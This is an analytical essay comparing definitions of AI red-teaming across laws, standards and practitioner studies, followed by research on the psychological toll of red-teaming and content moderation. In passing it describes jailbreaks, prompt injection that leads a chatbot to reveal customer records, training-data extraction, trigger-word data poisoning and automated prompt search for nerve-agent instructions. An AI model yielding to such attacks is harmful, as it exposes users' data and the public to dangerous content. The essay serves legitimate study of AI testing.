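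The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet these duties. It lists red-teaming and other adversarial testing as evaluation methods, along with benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people. To meet the code, testers must be at least as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities as a realistic wrongdoer, such as a terrorist, but they don't have to act out that role.

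The next table compares what each wording requires. "Usual" means that the text mentions a feature as common without requiring it.

| Definition | Adversary's stance | A team | Developer's cooperation | Setting | Target | Report or repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US security glossary | Required | Required | Permission from the target required | Operational | An organisation's security | Improvement is the objective |
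| University at Albany | Required | Not required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not specified | Someone must use the results |
| Executive Order 14110 | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usually controlled | Any flaw in an AI system | Separate reporting duty |
| NIST online glossary | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Usual | Usually controlled | Any flaw in an AI system | Not mentioned |
| NIST pilot, 2025 | Adversarial prompts or stress testing | Human testers, not necessarily a team | Not mentioned | NIST's test environment | An application's guardrails | Not mentioned |
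| Frontier Model Forum | Not required | Not required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Capabilities, outputs and infrastructure | Part of the wider process |
| EU AI Act | Implied by "adversarial" | Not required | Developer's own duty | Not mentioned | Systemic risks | Records required, with repair as an aim |
| NVIDIA formal definition | Required for content | Not required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Models and systems containing them | Not mentioned |

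### Five invented cases

Applying the definitions to five invented cases makes their differences easier to see. A user gets a public chatbot to write obscene limericks for fun and shows them only to her friends. A developer's staff run a script that sends a chatbot thousands of prompts and rewrites the promising ones until the chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent. A biologist working for the developer asks a model plain questions about dangerous pathogens and checks the answers against what she knows. An employee writes to the chatbot as a fifteen-year-old who has stopped going to school and can't see the point of anything. A moderator reads chats that a filter has flagged to decide whether to suspend the customers' accounts.

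| Case | Security glossary | Executive order | NIST pilot | Frontier Model Forum | EU AI Act | NVIDIA formal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak for fun | No | Probably not | No | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Automated script | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biologist | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
| Distressed teenager | No | Yes | If a guardrail applies | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
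| Moderator | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The user with the limericks doesn't meet the security glossary's definition because nobody authorised her. She falls short of the executive order's and the Forum's definitions because what she did wasn't structured, not because she lacked permission. If she had worked through a list of fifty tricks and noted which ones succeeded, she would have a decent claim to meet both, even if she never told the developer. The AI Act covers what developers must do, so what she did doesn't help anyone comply with it.

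Her case also shows most clearly where NVIDIA's two accounts disagree. The interviews included hobbyists, and NVIDIA lists fun and curiosity among people's motives. She tested limits by hand and meant no harm, and if she learned her tricks from other people online, she also took part in the team effort. But the word "systematically" in the formal definition probably excludes her. So does the working definition of red-teaming as probing "so that someone can report and fix" the failures, until she writes to the developer.

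The two NIST documents differ most on the script. It fits the online glossary's definition because it is a structured search for flaws. It doesn't fit the 2025 pilot's definition, which requires "human testers". Nor does it fit the pilot's category of model testing, which uses a pre-defined set of prompts, because the script keeps changing its prompts. The pilot therefore has no category for an adaptive attacker of the kind OpenAI used on GPT-6 Astra. This didn't matter in the pilot, which didn't use one, but it would be awkward in a general standard.

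The security glossary's definition excludes the script partly because of what the script targets. Instructions for a nerve agent could be a disaster for the public even if nobody breached the developer's own security. A red team might well use a script to break into the developer's network, but the people running it would then meet the definition, and the script would be one of their tools.

The biologist does nothing hostile. She asks questions, the model answers, and no safeguard fails because she may be using a version without any. The Forum's definition clearly covers her work, since it includes "harmful capabilities". The executive order covers it mainly through its second sentence, which mentions risks from misuse, because a model that answers biology questions correctly hardly has a flaw in the ordinary sense. That sentence is the best reason to count her work as red-teaming, but NIST's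 online glossary omits it. Under the AI Act, her work is clearly a model evaluation, but whether it is also adversarial testing depends on what "adversarial" requires.

The order also counted a model as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards against the dangerous uses, so the government's interest included what the model could do without them. The reporting duty covered tests of help with biological weapons, and it would be odd to exclude her results because her requests were polite.

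The tester who plays the teenager resembles Gillespie and colleagues' benign user. Like many attackers, she is pretending, but the person she plays isn't an adversary. The executive order's definition covers her because it treats adversarial methods as usual but not required, and a cold or dangerous reply from the chatbot would be undesirable behaviour. "Stress testing" in NIST's pilot could cover her, but only if the application has a guardrail about users in distress. If she talks as such a teenager might, without trying to make the application fail, her session looks more like the pilot's field testing.

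The difficult phrase in NVIDIA's definition is "adversarial manipulation". An adult who lies about her age and state of mind is manipulating in a sense, but a real fifteen-year-old could send the same messages without manipulating anyone. It would be strange if the same conversation revealed a failure when an adult typed it but not when a child did. The definition avoids that result only if the pretence itself counts as adversarial.

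All six definitions exclude the moderator because they require someone to test, probe or imitate an attack, and reading a conversation is none of these. The definitions differ widely on teams, settings and cooperation, but those clauses don't affect this result. The EU's definition of content moderation may not cover her either, at least where she is judging the chatbot's half of the conversation, so under the official wording she could be doing neither red-teaming nor content moderation.

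A moderator's finding may still be more urgent than a red team's. NIST's Generative AI Profile describes an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly contributes to harm, such as an injury or a violation of rights. A flagged chat showing that a customer followed dangerous medical advice may record an incident, while a red-teamer who gets the same advice has found a way for one to happen. If the moderator copies the customer's prompt into a new chat to see whether the advice comes back, she has started to test the system, although one repeated prompt is barely a structured effort.

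### What is in force

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, so the American definition of AI red-teaming that people still quote comes from an order that no longer has legal force. The definition's first sentence remains in NIST's glossary because the agency had put it into separate, voluntary guidance, which the revocation didn't withdraw.

Trump signed his own order on frontier models in 2026. It sets up a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. CIO Dive reports that the review is voluntary for companies, and that Trump scrapped an earlier version because he thought it could have been "a blocker" to innovation. Benchmarking helps a government decide which models are powerful enough to need attention, and keeping the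 tests classified prevents developers from training on the questions.

Some state laws give the term legal effect. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to companies that discover their own violations through, among other means, "adversarial testing or red-team testing". It doesn't define either phrase. A company that found a violation with an automated script would presumably argue that the script was one or the other. If it was neither, the company could still point to the general word "testing" in the same provision.

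Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, had a similar defence for companies that found and repaired a violation, but referred to red-teaming as NIST defines or uses the term. Legislators have since reopened the law. The cross-reference was a reasonable way to avoid writing another definition, but a year later it would have pointed to documents that disagree about whether a machine can do red-teaming.

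The EU AI Act's duty to conduct adversarial testing, the firmest legal requirement in this area, has applied since August 2025, but the Act does not define "adversarial testing". Developers can consult the code of practice to see what regulators expect, but following it is optional.

Technical standards are starting to add some detail. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, ETSI EN 304 223, from a European standards body, requires security tests before an AI system's release and again before an operator deploys it. The tests must cover misuse, manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information, and the standard encourages the use of independent testers. HackerOne presents this as support for AI red-teaming, a service it sells. The requirements overlap heavily with NVIDIA's security red-teaming, but as HackerOne describes them, they don't clearly cover a chatbot's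 reply to a distressed teenager.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, an international project that the two standards bodies registered in April 2025, is the most direct attempt at a common definition. It is entirely about red-teaming and is meant to apply to all types of AI system. Its scope includes definitions and terminology, methods for planning and carrying out an assessment, and procedures for reporting the findings. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute's entry for the project, still lists it as planned work.

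ISO has continued work on related documents while Part 7 remains unfinished. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, published in November 2025, applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI in general. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, a draft on assessing text generators, includes red-teaming among its methods and builds on Part 7. Even when Part 7 appears, it will be a technical specification, binding only if a law or a contract adopts it. A customer who wants people, rather than a script, to attack a product will have to put that in the contract.

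## How practitioners use the word and how broad it should be

Practitioners use the word "red-teaming" without a shared definition, which standards bodies are still working on. In its March 2023 system card for GPT-4, OpenAI uses "red teamers" for people who did stress testing and boundary testing as well as red-teaming. The company says it did so "for simplicity" and to match the language it had used with its collaborators. Singh and colleagues point out that OpenAI also calls for clearer terminology in the same document.

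The word also covers work that resembles a controlled trial in medicine. In 2023 the RAND Corporation had people play malicious actors planning a biological attack, and compared the plans made with a language model to those made without one. RAND called this red-teaming, which fits the word's historical use because the participants were playing the enemy.

### Six exercises and 104 papers

For their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues searched reports and news stories for recent red-teaming exercises and found six they could compare. These were Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, DeepMind's automated attack on its Gopher chatbot, two exercises at Anthropic, and the public event at DEF CON in 2023. Crowdworkers and DEF CON visitors spent roughly 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the companies reported six or seven months of testing before release. Some early work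 that companies called red-teaming was mostly open-ended experimentation to learn what a model could do.

All six exercises found harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The developers may have been able to fix what the testers found, or the testers may never have had the power to stop a release. The survey leans towards the second explanation, suggesting that a company's own staff may never recommend blocking a release because of their conflicting interests, and that outsiders who might recommend it usually can't enforce it. Six cases, all from before 2024, are too few to show which explanation is right.

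The survey also sorted 104 research papers by the kind of harm they studied. Of these, 69 dealt with what it calls dissentive risks, meaning harms that people may define differently or take more or less seriously, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt with consentive risks, meaning outputs that a properly working model should not produce in any context, such as someone's private data or a phishing email. Fourteen covered both. The last two covered neither, because their methods leave testers to work out from scratch what counts as a harm.

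The boundary between these groups is also open to dispute. The survey classes phishing emails as consentive and bomb-making instructions as dissentive, noting that related information is on Wikipedia. But a company can have a legitimate use for a phishing email, such as testing its own staff. The researchers acknowledge that real risks lie on a spectrum. They still conclude that the field puts too much effort into harms that may be acceptable in some contexts, but a count of papers can't establish that. People may disagree about whether a particular diet is dangerous for a particular user, but their disagreement is little reason to stop testing for dangerous diet advice.

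The methods varied as much as the harms. People attacked by hand in 20 papers and with help from AI in 42. In another 14, a program kept altering a prompt until something went wrong, and in 28 the attacks targeted a specific weakness, such as the training data or a language the model handles badly. Feffer and colleagues say that researchers have described all of this as red-teaming. However, they also searched for "jailbreak" and included papers on jailbreaking because the techniques were similar in spirit, so the total partly depends on what they chose to count.

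### What people in the job count

Interviews give a better idea of what practitioners mean. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China. Two of them, who worked for outsourcing firms, gave the most traditional answer. One described the job as "simulating adversarial hackers to discover the problems in networks or systems". Clients hire these firms to examine systems that somebody else has built, which may be why the two interviewees think of the job as a break-in.

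Technology company employees put more weight on how a system responds and how its users react. Five interviewees, from companies, universities and government, stressed finding harmful content before the public sees it. One was the outside risk management expert who compared red-teamers to content moderators.

Practitioners' descriptions of their job don't always match the work they do. The other contractor who stressed technical attack also told the interviewers about fabricating news of weather disasters, adding entertaining touches to make it more engaging. His managers at first thought the material might bring in traffic on social media. Later they were furious and ordered the team to stop attacking because, he said, "They want the blue team to win." Fake disaster news is a content harm, so he was doing the kind of red-teaming that his own description left out.

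Several interviewees also did defensive work that a blue team would handle in a traditional exercise. One engineer described simulating attacks on an app and then working out where and how to fix it.

The way Ren and colleagues chose participants made them likely to find that red-teaming and moderation overlap. They looked for people whose work involved harm to users, and they listed "harmful content moderation" among the activities that qualified. They turned away two people who red-teamed AI systems in textile factories, where the risk was substandard cloth. The interviews therefore show that some practitioners see the two jobs as similar, but not how common this view is. The two people turned away also show that some use "red-teaming" for testing that has nothing to do with offensive text.

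Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed a different group, 22 people who create or reuse collections of adversarial prompts. Twenty of them thought of red-teaming as a search through a practically endless number of possible prompts for the ones that make a model fail. One participant called it "a very hard exploration problem". These people judged their work by how often attacks succeeded, how much of the space of possible prompts they covered and how varied the prompts were.

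The other two practitioners saw red-teaming as a way to detect inappropriate content. One had a language model try to make another model contradict itself. The other collected forum discussions in which people tried to "tame" a social chatbot, and sorted the users' actions into six types of risk. He called this red-teaming because the users were attempting jailbreaks, although he said it could also be considered traditional research on hate speech. His team studied attacks that other people had already made, which is closer to what a moderator does, but the team didn't have to decide whether to remove anything.

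Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to training. They link the search view to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and the detection view to natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text. The study's figures don't fit this very well. Fourteen of the participants described themselves as experts in language models or language processing, but only two held the detection view. Another possible reason is that people in this field publish success rates, whatever their training.

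This sample was selective too. Fifteen participants were doctoral students and only three came from industry. The researchers had searched for public datasets labelled "red teaming" and left out any about security exploits or code, which helps explain why nobody described breaking into a network.

How these practitioners defined the task affected which failures they could find. Nineteen of the 22 studied single prompts and answers, so they would miss failures that take several messages to appear. Those who reused an existing dataset mostly adopted its definition of harm too, although one deleted 100 prompts from a well-known dataset because he disagreed with how it treated copyright. Others weren't sure whether a model that recites Ed Sheeran's lyrics has failed. None of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with anyone outside computer science.

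### When prompting is the whole exercise

Visitors to the DEF CON event tried to get models to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem, or to reveal a fake credit card number. CSET argued in an article soon afterwards that calling this red-teaming drops much of the word's meaning in cybersecurity. Typing clever prompts into a finished chatbot is closer to stress testing.

The article responds to a practical worry. Attackers can steal a model and remove its controls, tamper with its training data so that a trigger word sets off bad behaviour, or extract private data through other software connected to the model. A tester who only writes prompts could miss most of these attacks, and couldn't test the many AI systems that don't take written instructions. A company might then truthfully say it had red-teamed a model that was still easy to steal.

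Some security professionals think the term is used too broadly. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that the security community gets "really salty" about people who test for fairness or ethics and call it red-teaming: "They say, that's not really red-teaming." Another, whom they call Will, said that most of what passes for AI red-teaming is a scan for ordinary problems that the developer should have caught before release. "Red teams are for the stuff you haven't considered," he said.

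Singh's group describes these arguments as boundary-work, a sociologist's term for how members of a profession define it by saying what neighbouring professions don't do. Security consultants have a stake in who may call themselves red-teamers, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

Will's test is hard to apply from outside because it counts an attack as red-teaming only if the company had never thought of it, and a customer has no way to know that. The same attack could be red-teaming at one company and routine quality control at a competitor.

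The objection to prompting is also weaker than it first appears, because a prompt can breach security. The practitioner who spoke of salty colleagues explained that a language model receives its owner's instructions and its users' messages in the same place, so it can treat a user's message as an instruction from its owner. A tester could use this to get the model to reveal customer records.

CSET would still count prompt-writers as red-teamers. It asks for a shared definition that includes both security, meaning defence against malicious actors, and safety, meaning less harm from misuse or malfunction. It objects that people use the word too narrowly, which is nearly the opposite of the purists' complaint.

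### The whole system

Majumdar and colleagues would widen the word much further. They divide the life of an AI system into seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and want a red team at all of them, so attacks on the model itself would be only one part of the work. At the start, the team would question the project itself and ask what the system must never do. During design, it would look at how people might rely on the system too much. When the system shuts down, it would check for private data left in backups and for users who might be confused by the replacement.

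Many failures start outside the model. If a meal planner takes its list of allergies from an outdated database, hours of prompting may never reveal the mistake, but someone who asks where the data comes from could find it in an afternoon. A red team that arrives a week before launch is also poorly placed to suggest that the company shouldn't build the product.

A definition this broad excludes little. Checking data quality, reviewing access rights and planning for a system's retirement are sensible, but most organisations already have names for them. The paper describes red-teaming as collaborative and says its goal shouldn't be to find ways to break the system, which removes the feature most people would recognise first. It also calls red-teaming only a small part of a more complete set of tools, although its own version includes many of the others.

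Majumdar and colleagues guard against empty claims differently, by asking organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and confirm that the fix hasn't caused a new problem. They call red-teaming without this process "merely a performative exercise", so a company that held one meeting about backups would not qualify. Their framework is still a proposal, with no trial reported in the paper, and they acknowledge that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to systems whose behaviour is partly random.

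### The public's experience of harm

Singh and colleagues wrote their report for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit. They interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events. Like Majumdar's group, they value critical thinking above any fixed method. The two groups aren't entirely independent, since Majumdar and one of his co-authors also belong to the alliance. Singh's group adds the claim that people who live with AI systems should help decide what counts as a failure.

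The public had very different tasks at the three events. At DEF CON, participants competed for points by finding any of 21 kinds of weakness in models from eight developers. In the AI Democracy Projects, state and local election officials and other experts put the same election questions to five models and rated the answers for bias, accuracy, completeness and harmfulness. At an event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, participants both attacked AI systems and tried them out in "key areas of Black life". The organisers called it purple-teaming, a security term for exercises in which attackers and defenders cooperate.

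Of these, only DEF CON looks much like an attack. An election official who asks a chatbot where to vote is asking what any voter might ask, but she knows the right answer. This is a good test, and the developer's own employees probably couldn't do it as well. It isn't obvious that it needs the same name as an attempt to steal a credit card number.

The Adversarial Nibbler challenge of July 2023 provides better support for a broad meaning. It asked people to find innocent-looking prompts that made an image generator produce something unsafe. "People eating fried chicken and watermelon" led to racist stereotypes of Black people, and prompts containing the words "full body", "beach" and "ocean" produced nudity. The participants were deliberately searching for failures, even though their prompts were harmless. A definition that required testers to imitate an attacker would exclude them, along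 with a kind of failure that ordinary users could easily run into.

Inviting the public to a contest doesn't guarantee that their concerns will be examined, because participants focus on what earns points, and the organisers choose that in advance. Public events are also meant to teach people how these models fail. CSET criticised the label but thought DEF CON did this well. However, an event can teach visitors a lot without leading to any changes in the models.

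Singh and colleagues, whose nonprofit partner helped host the DEF CON event, are wary of standardising red-teaming. A standard list of checks soon becomes predictable, and a red team is supposed to find what routine checks miss. This is a good argument against prescribing the attacks, but a much weaker one against prescribing what a company should tell people about them afterwards.

### Security theatre

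Feffer and colleagues accept red-teaming as a "big-tent idea" that covers many kinds of evaluation. They object when companies and regulators present it as the answer to every worry about AI. In their view, that verges on security theatre, meaning visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them much. No exercise tests for everything, and a team looking for toxic replies may never notice that the model writes convincing phishing emails. Red-teaming cannot address some problems at all, such as the environmental impact of AI.

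Their evidence is mostly about what happened after the testing. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none came with a complete account of its cost. It was often hard to tell whether anyone had dealt with the problems. Researchers who reported jailbreaks to developers mostly found that the weaknesses persisted. One exception was a team that got ChatGPT to reveal parts of its training data and told OpenAI. The team published its paper 90 days later, and only then did OpenAI make changes.

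Missing information shows that the public can't rely on the label "red-teaming", though it can't prove that the testing was for show. A company that quietly fixed every problem would look the same from outside as one that fixed none, and companies may do effective work in private, according to the survey. Even firms with red-teaming experience seem to have found the term too vague, since they asked for more concrete guidance in comments to NIST.

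The word may have come to cover so much for an innocent reason. A practitioner in AI safety told Singh and colleagues that red-teaming makes up for the lack of good ways to evaluate generative models: "red-teaming is our evaluation to some extent." A company that trusts only one method will probably use it even on problems it doesn't suit.

### Narrow or broad

Red-teaming could be defined narrowly, as authorised people imitating a particular attacker against a working system and reporting what they achieved. If everyone accepted that definition, a customer could check a claim of red-teaming fairly easily by asking who the testers were, whom they imitated and how far they got. A developer that had only run a list of prompts through its model could no longer call that red-teaming.

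A narrow definition would not by itself cause social harms to go untested, though that is the usual objection to it. A company could hire the same people to look for racist images and call the work a safety evaluation. Social harms would be at a disadvantage only if something else depended on the word, such as a legal duty, a budget or a manager's attention. In 2023 and 2024 a good deal did depend on it, because President Biden's order attached a reporting duty to red-team tests and companies were setting up teams with that name. People who cared about discrimination therefore had a sensible reason to want red-teaming to cover it along with weapons and hacking.

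A broad meaning has the opposite problem of including too much. It covers the election officials and the innocent-looking prompts, but also the developer that only runs a list of old prompts. That developer could truthfully say it had red-teamed its model, but a customer would learn almost nothing from the claim. Broad use also lets a company gain credibility from the word's association with cybersecurity, because readers who know it from that field may imagine skilled intruders working for weeks.

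Neither meaning says much about quality. A narrow exercise can be lazy, and a broad one can be excellent.

### Asking for the facts instead

Feffer and colleagues propose a bank of questions for a team to answer before, during and after an exercise. The most important questions cover the target, the threat model, the testers and the outcome. In this invented example, two companies advertise a "red-teamed" meal planner and then answer the questions on these four topics.

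| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The language model alone | The finished app |
| Threat model | Users who want hateful text | Ill users who ask for ordinary diet advice, and outsiders who want medical records |
| Testers | An attacker model that wrote 50,000 prompts | Six dietitians and two security testers, for three weeks |
| Outcome | 400 hateful replies and a new filter | Eleven dangerous diets and one data leak, with repairs that delayed release by a month |

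A hospital choosing between the two apps no longer needs to know which company used the term "red-teaming" correctly. The second company tested what the hospital cares about. A social network that wanted to publish the planner's replies might care more about the first company's results.

The question bank covers much more than these four points, including whether the testers' resources matched those of a real adversary, what blind spots the team might have and who is responsible for repairs. It also has teams set a threshold of acceptable risk before they begin. If the companies in the six cases had published their thresholds, readers could tell whether the companies released their models because the results were good enough or because no result would have stopped the release.

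Many practitioners would find some of the questions hard to answer. When Ren and colleagues asked red-teamers whom they were trying to protect, the replies were vague and inconsistent. One said teenagers, another said people who easily believe what they read, and a third said "only consumers" of the company's shopping platform. Someone who has borrowed all her prompts from an existing dataset may have only the threat model that came with it. Discovering this before the exercise starts is useful, and a definition of red-teaming wouldn't reveal it.

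The bank doesn't define red-teaming, since a team running a benchmark could answer most of the same questions. The answers would still help readers judge an exercise, for example by revealing that the "testers" were a fixed list of 500 prompts. A more serious weakness is that answering is voluntary, and companies can withhold details if they justify doing so. The bank is also untested. Feffer and colleagues present it as the start of a conversation and leave its evaluation to future work.

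Full answers also can't make a poor exercise adequate. A company could honestly report that two interns spent an afternoon testing the wrong version of the model. That may be enough for a customer, who can buy something else, but a regulator who wants to prevent harm needs a minimum standard. Such a standard fits poorly in a general definition of red-teaming, because a test for stolen data and a test for bad medical advice need different people. The regulator could instead write the requirement directly, without using the word "red-teaming". For example, a rule could require that clinicians try to get dangerous advice out of the finished product and that the developer fix what they find before release.

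## What the work does to the people who do it

Clinicians who red-team a chatbot may have to write to it as patients in danger, read its replies and try again whenever the answer is safe. An afternoon of this might only be tiring, but other red-teamers write as abusers or terrorists, and some do it for a living. In a January 2024 *Boston Globe* article, which Pendse and colleagues quote, Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong described the "deep emotional toll" of their own red-teaming. They expected to remember one image, of a dead face held up by its hair, for far too long.

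Content moderators also see disturbing material, often pictures of real people. The claim that red-teaming carries a different burden therefore depends on the red-teamer having asked the model for the material, not on how bad the material is.

### Why asking for it might be worse

Pendse and colleagues call this kind of work interactional labour. The worker plays a malicious person, produces distressing material with the model, documents it and starts again. The researchers give two psychological explanations for why taking part might do more harm than watching.

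Red-teaming might cause moral injury, a concept from research on war veterans. Brett Litz and colleagues, who proposed it, describe the guilt and shame that can come from "perpetrating, failing to prevent, or bearing witness to" acts that violate a person's deeply held moral beliefs. A red-teamer who gets a model to write a neo-Nazi recruitment leaflet has, in a sense, commissioned it. The definition also covers a moderator who watches a video of abuse she could not prevent, so moral injury doesn't explain why red-teaming would hurt people more than moderation does.

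The other explanation is E. Tory Higgins's self-discrepancy theory, which holds that people feel guilt, shame or anxiety when who they think they are doesn't match who they want to be or think they ought to be. A tester who thinks of herself as kind may find she is very good at inventing cruelties. Moderators have similarly worried that being able to do the job meant something was wrong with them. A red-teamer has more reason to worry, because her skill is in getting the material made rather than in judging and tolerating it.

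An obvious objection to both explanations is that a red-teamer hurts nobody, knows she is talking to a program, and is trying to make it behave better. Whether knowing this protects her is an empirical question, and much of the evidence that Pendse and colleagues cite comes from people who do other work.

### Soldiers, actors and a virtual victim

Several studies of American veterans found more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) among those who had killed someone in war, even after controlling for demographic differences and how much violence the veterans had experienced. These studies are relevant because they try to separate the effects of committing violence from those of witnessing it, but red-teamers have done nothing comparable to killing a person. Slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of depression and anxiety, which Pendse and colleagues link to their active part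 in the killing. But these workers kill real animals, and their job differs from testing a chatbot in many other ways.

A 2006 experiment by Mel Slater and colleagues comes closer. It repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which volunteers followed orders to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In Slater's version, participants gave shocks to a virtual woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory task. They knew she wasn't real, but their bodies and behaviour still showed stress and anxiety. Stress also rose above baseline in participants who communicated with her only through text, though by less.

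Knowing that the other party is a program doesn't prevent stress, even in a text chat. But Slater's experiment measured stress at the time, not lasting harm. Its participants also faced a simulated victim. A red-teamer who asks a chatbot for a hateful leaflet usually doesn't, but one who plays a bully while the chatbot plays the child does.

Actors may be the best parallel for testers who role-play. Pendse and colleagues cite accounts of actors who played patients with depression or advancing cancer for medical trainees and then noticed similar symptoms in their own lives. Others had nightmares about their characters' traumas. These individual cases don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest it isn't limited to people who play villains. A tester who writes as a despairing fifteen-year-old may have to imagine that despair for hours, even though she isn't breaking any moral rule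 of her own.

### What studies of moderators have found

*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) reports that only a few very recent studies have tried to measure or improve moderators' well-being, and that researchers don't agree on what to measure. This research ought to be further along, because moderation is an older job than AI red-teaming and involves a lot of money. Journalists have put the industry's value at $8 billion in 2024, and companies have paid tens of millions of dollars in settlements to moderators with PTSD.

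Pendse and colleagues write that Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed 188 moderators and found moderate to severe distress in 93.1% of them. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes what appears to be the same survey, but gives 167 respondents, 53% of whom had clinical levels of distress. Different cut-offs might explain part of the gap, but the 93.1% is too uncertain to use until someone reconciles the two accounts. The abstract of the survey paper, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, supports the more modest claim that moderators who saw distressing content more often were also more distressed.

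Spence and a colleague later repeated the survey with 160 moderators from a technology company's pool and, according to Gauthier and colleagues, got similar results. The resulting paper, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, also reports that moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds to decide about an item and may make thousands of these decisions in a shift.

Gauthier and colleagues, psychologists at the University of Washington, carried out two studies. In one, they gave questionnaires to 166 moderators recruited through contractors, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On average, the moderators spent three hours a day on potentially distressing material and reported about 13 unwanted memories of it in the previous two weeks. Nearly half (48.5%) scored above the cut-off for probable depression, and 25.9% scored above the one for PTSD. Among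 the 90 who had reported a qualifying trauma, the PTSD figure was 47.8%.

The other study used clinical interviews to compare 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people of similar age, income and education who labelled data or did technical support. Interviewers found a current mood disorder in three of the moderators and in nobody from the comparison group. Eleven moderators had experienced major depression at some point in their lives, compared with seven people in the other group.

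The results for PTSD are harder to interpret. Five moderators had scored above the cut-off on the questionnaire, but interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one moderator. The interviewers did give moderators much higher severity scores on average than the other workers, but the method seems to explain part of that difference. They rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, which by their count included all 19 moderators but only one of the other 26 workers.

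The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists repeated exposure to traumatic material at work, including on a screen, as a possible cause of PTSD. It refers to details of "the traumatic event(s)", so it's unclear whether it covers an atrocity that a model made up.

Nobody had assessed these moderators before they took the job, so some of them may already have been depressed. Ten of the 26 people in the comparison group reported hazardous drinking, compared with two of the moderators. Three months later, the groups no longer differed on depression.

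The hours spent on distressing material did not predict who had worse symptoms in either study. Habitual negative thoughts were a much better predictor, and people who rated their workplace culture as worse were more depressed. Gauthier and colleagues warn against concluding that hours don't matter. Most of the moderators spent about four hours a day or less on such material, perhaps because employers had already set limits, so there was little variation to study. They also extend their recommendations to red-teaming, but they compared moderators only with data labellers and support staff.

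### Red-teamers and moderators in the same study

In the summer of 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22 (*AURA*, 2024). Nine of the people surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red-teaming.

The study describes differences between the jobs but doesn't test them. Nine red-teamers would be too few for a convincing test, and five of them also did other content work, so it would be hard to know which job had caused a symptom. Its results, like those of Gauthier and colleagues, therefore can't show whether red-teaming is harder on people than moderation.

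Some interviews support the idea that producing the material matters. One worker had to "dive into white supremacist blogs" to learn how people there use language. Zhang and colleagues report that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce something harmful. Another red-teamer liked using a prepared list of prompts because it let them think, "okay, I didn't come up with this." They still had to read the model's responses, so the relief presumably came from not having written the prompts.

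Red-teamers also spent less time handling harmful material, a median of 15 hours a week, while most people in the survey did so for 30 to 40. Even if red-teaming is worse per hour, moderators might have more symptoms overall.

Pendse and colleagues cite the study by Zhang and colleagues for moral injury, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance among red-teamers. This overstates the evidence, because Zhang and colleagues mostly report these symptoms for content workers in general. The 67 people surveyed rated their sleep between fair and good on average, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Those who worked longer without a break tended to sleep worse.

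Zhang and colleagues later showed their list of eleven challenges to 14 content workers, and moral injury was among the three they agreed with least. This is weak evidence against moral injury in red-teaming, because only one of the 14 identified as an AI tester.

### Twenty people attack a stereotype about themselves

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured how people felt immediately before and after red-teaming. The participants were South Koreans who had studied at universities outside Seoul. Such a university is called a *jibangdae*, a derogatory word implying that its graduates are second-rate. This prejudice affects hiring, dating and marriage.

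The researchers chose 20 of the 117 people who expressed interest. They asked applicants about discomfort the stereotype had caused them, and turned away seven whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested they were at higher risk. Each participant had a 20-minute introduction and then 45 minutes to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express the stereotype.

Many participants based their attacks on their own lives. A private tutor, who had heard that parents in one area wanted only graduates of prestigious universities, had the model play a parent mocking a tutor after an interview. Another participant posed as someone about to have a blind date with a *jibangdae* graduate and asked whether it was worth going. Altogether, the participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

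The next table gives the changes. The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, and researchers usually call 0.8 or more large. The last two effect sizes aren't in the paper but can be calculated from its test statistics.

| What the scale measured | After red-teaming | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Higher | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Higher | 1.00 |
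| Awareness of stigma | Higher | 0.71 |
| Esteem for one's own group | Lower | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 |
| Positive feelings | No significant change | 0.08 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that participants' esteem for their group fell while their personal self-esteem stayed stable. But personal self-esteem scores also fell slightly, and a study of 20 people is usually too small to detect a change of that size. The fall in group esteem was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The evidence that distress and negative feelings increased is much stronger.

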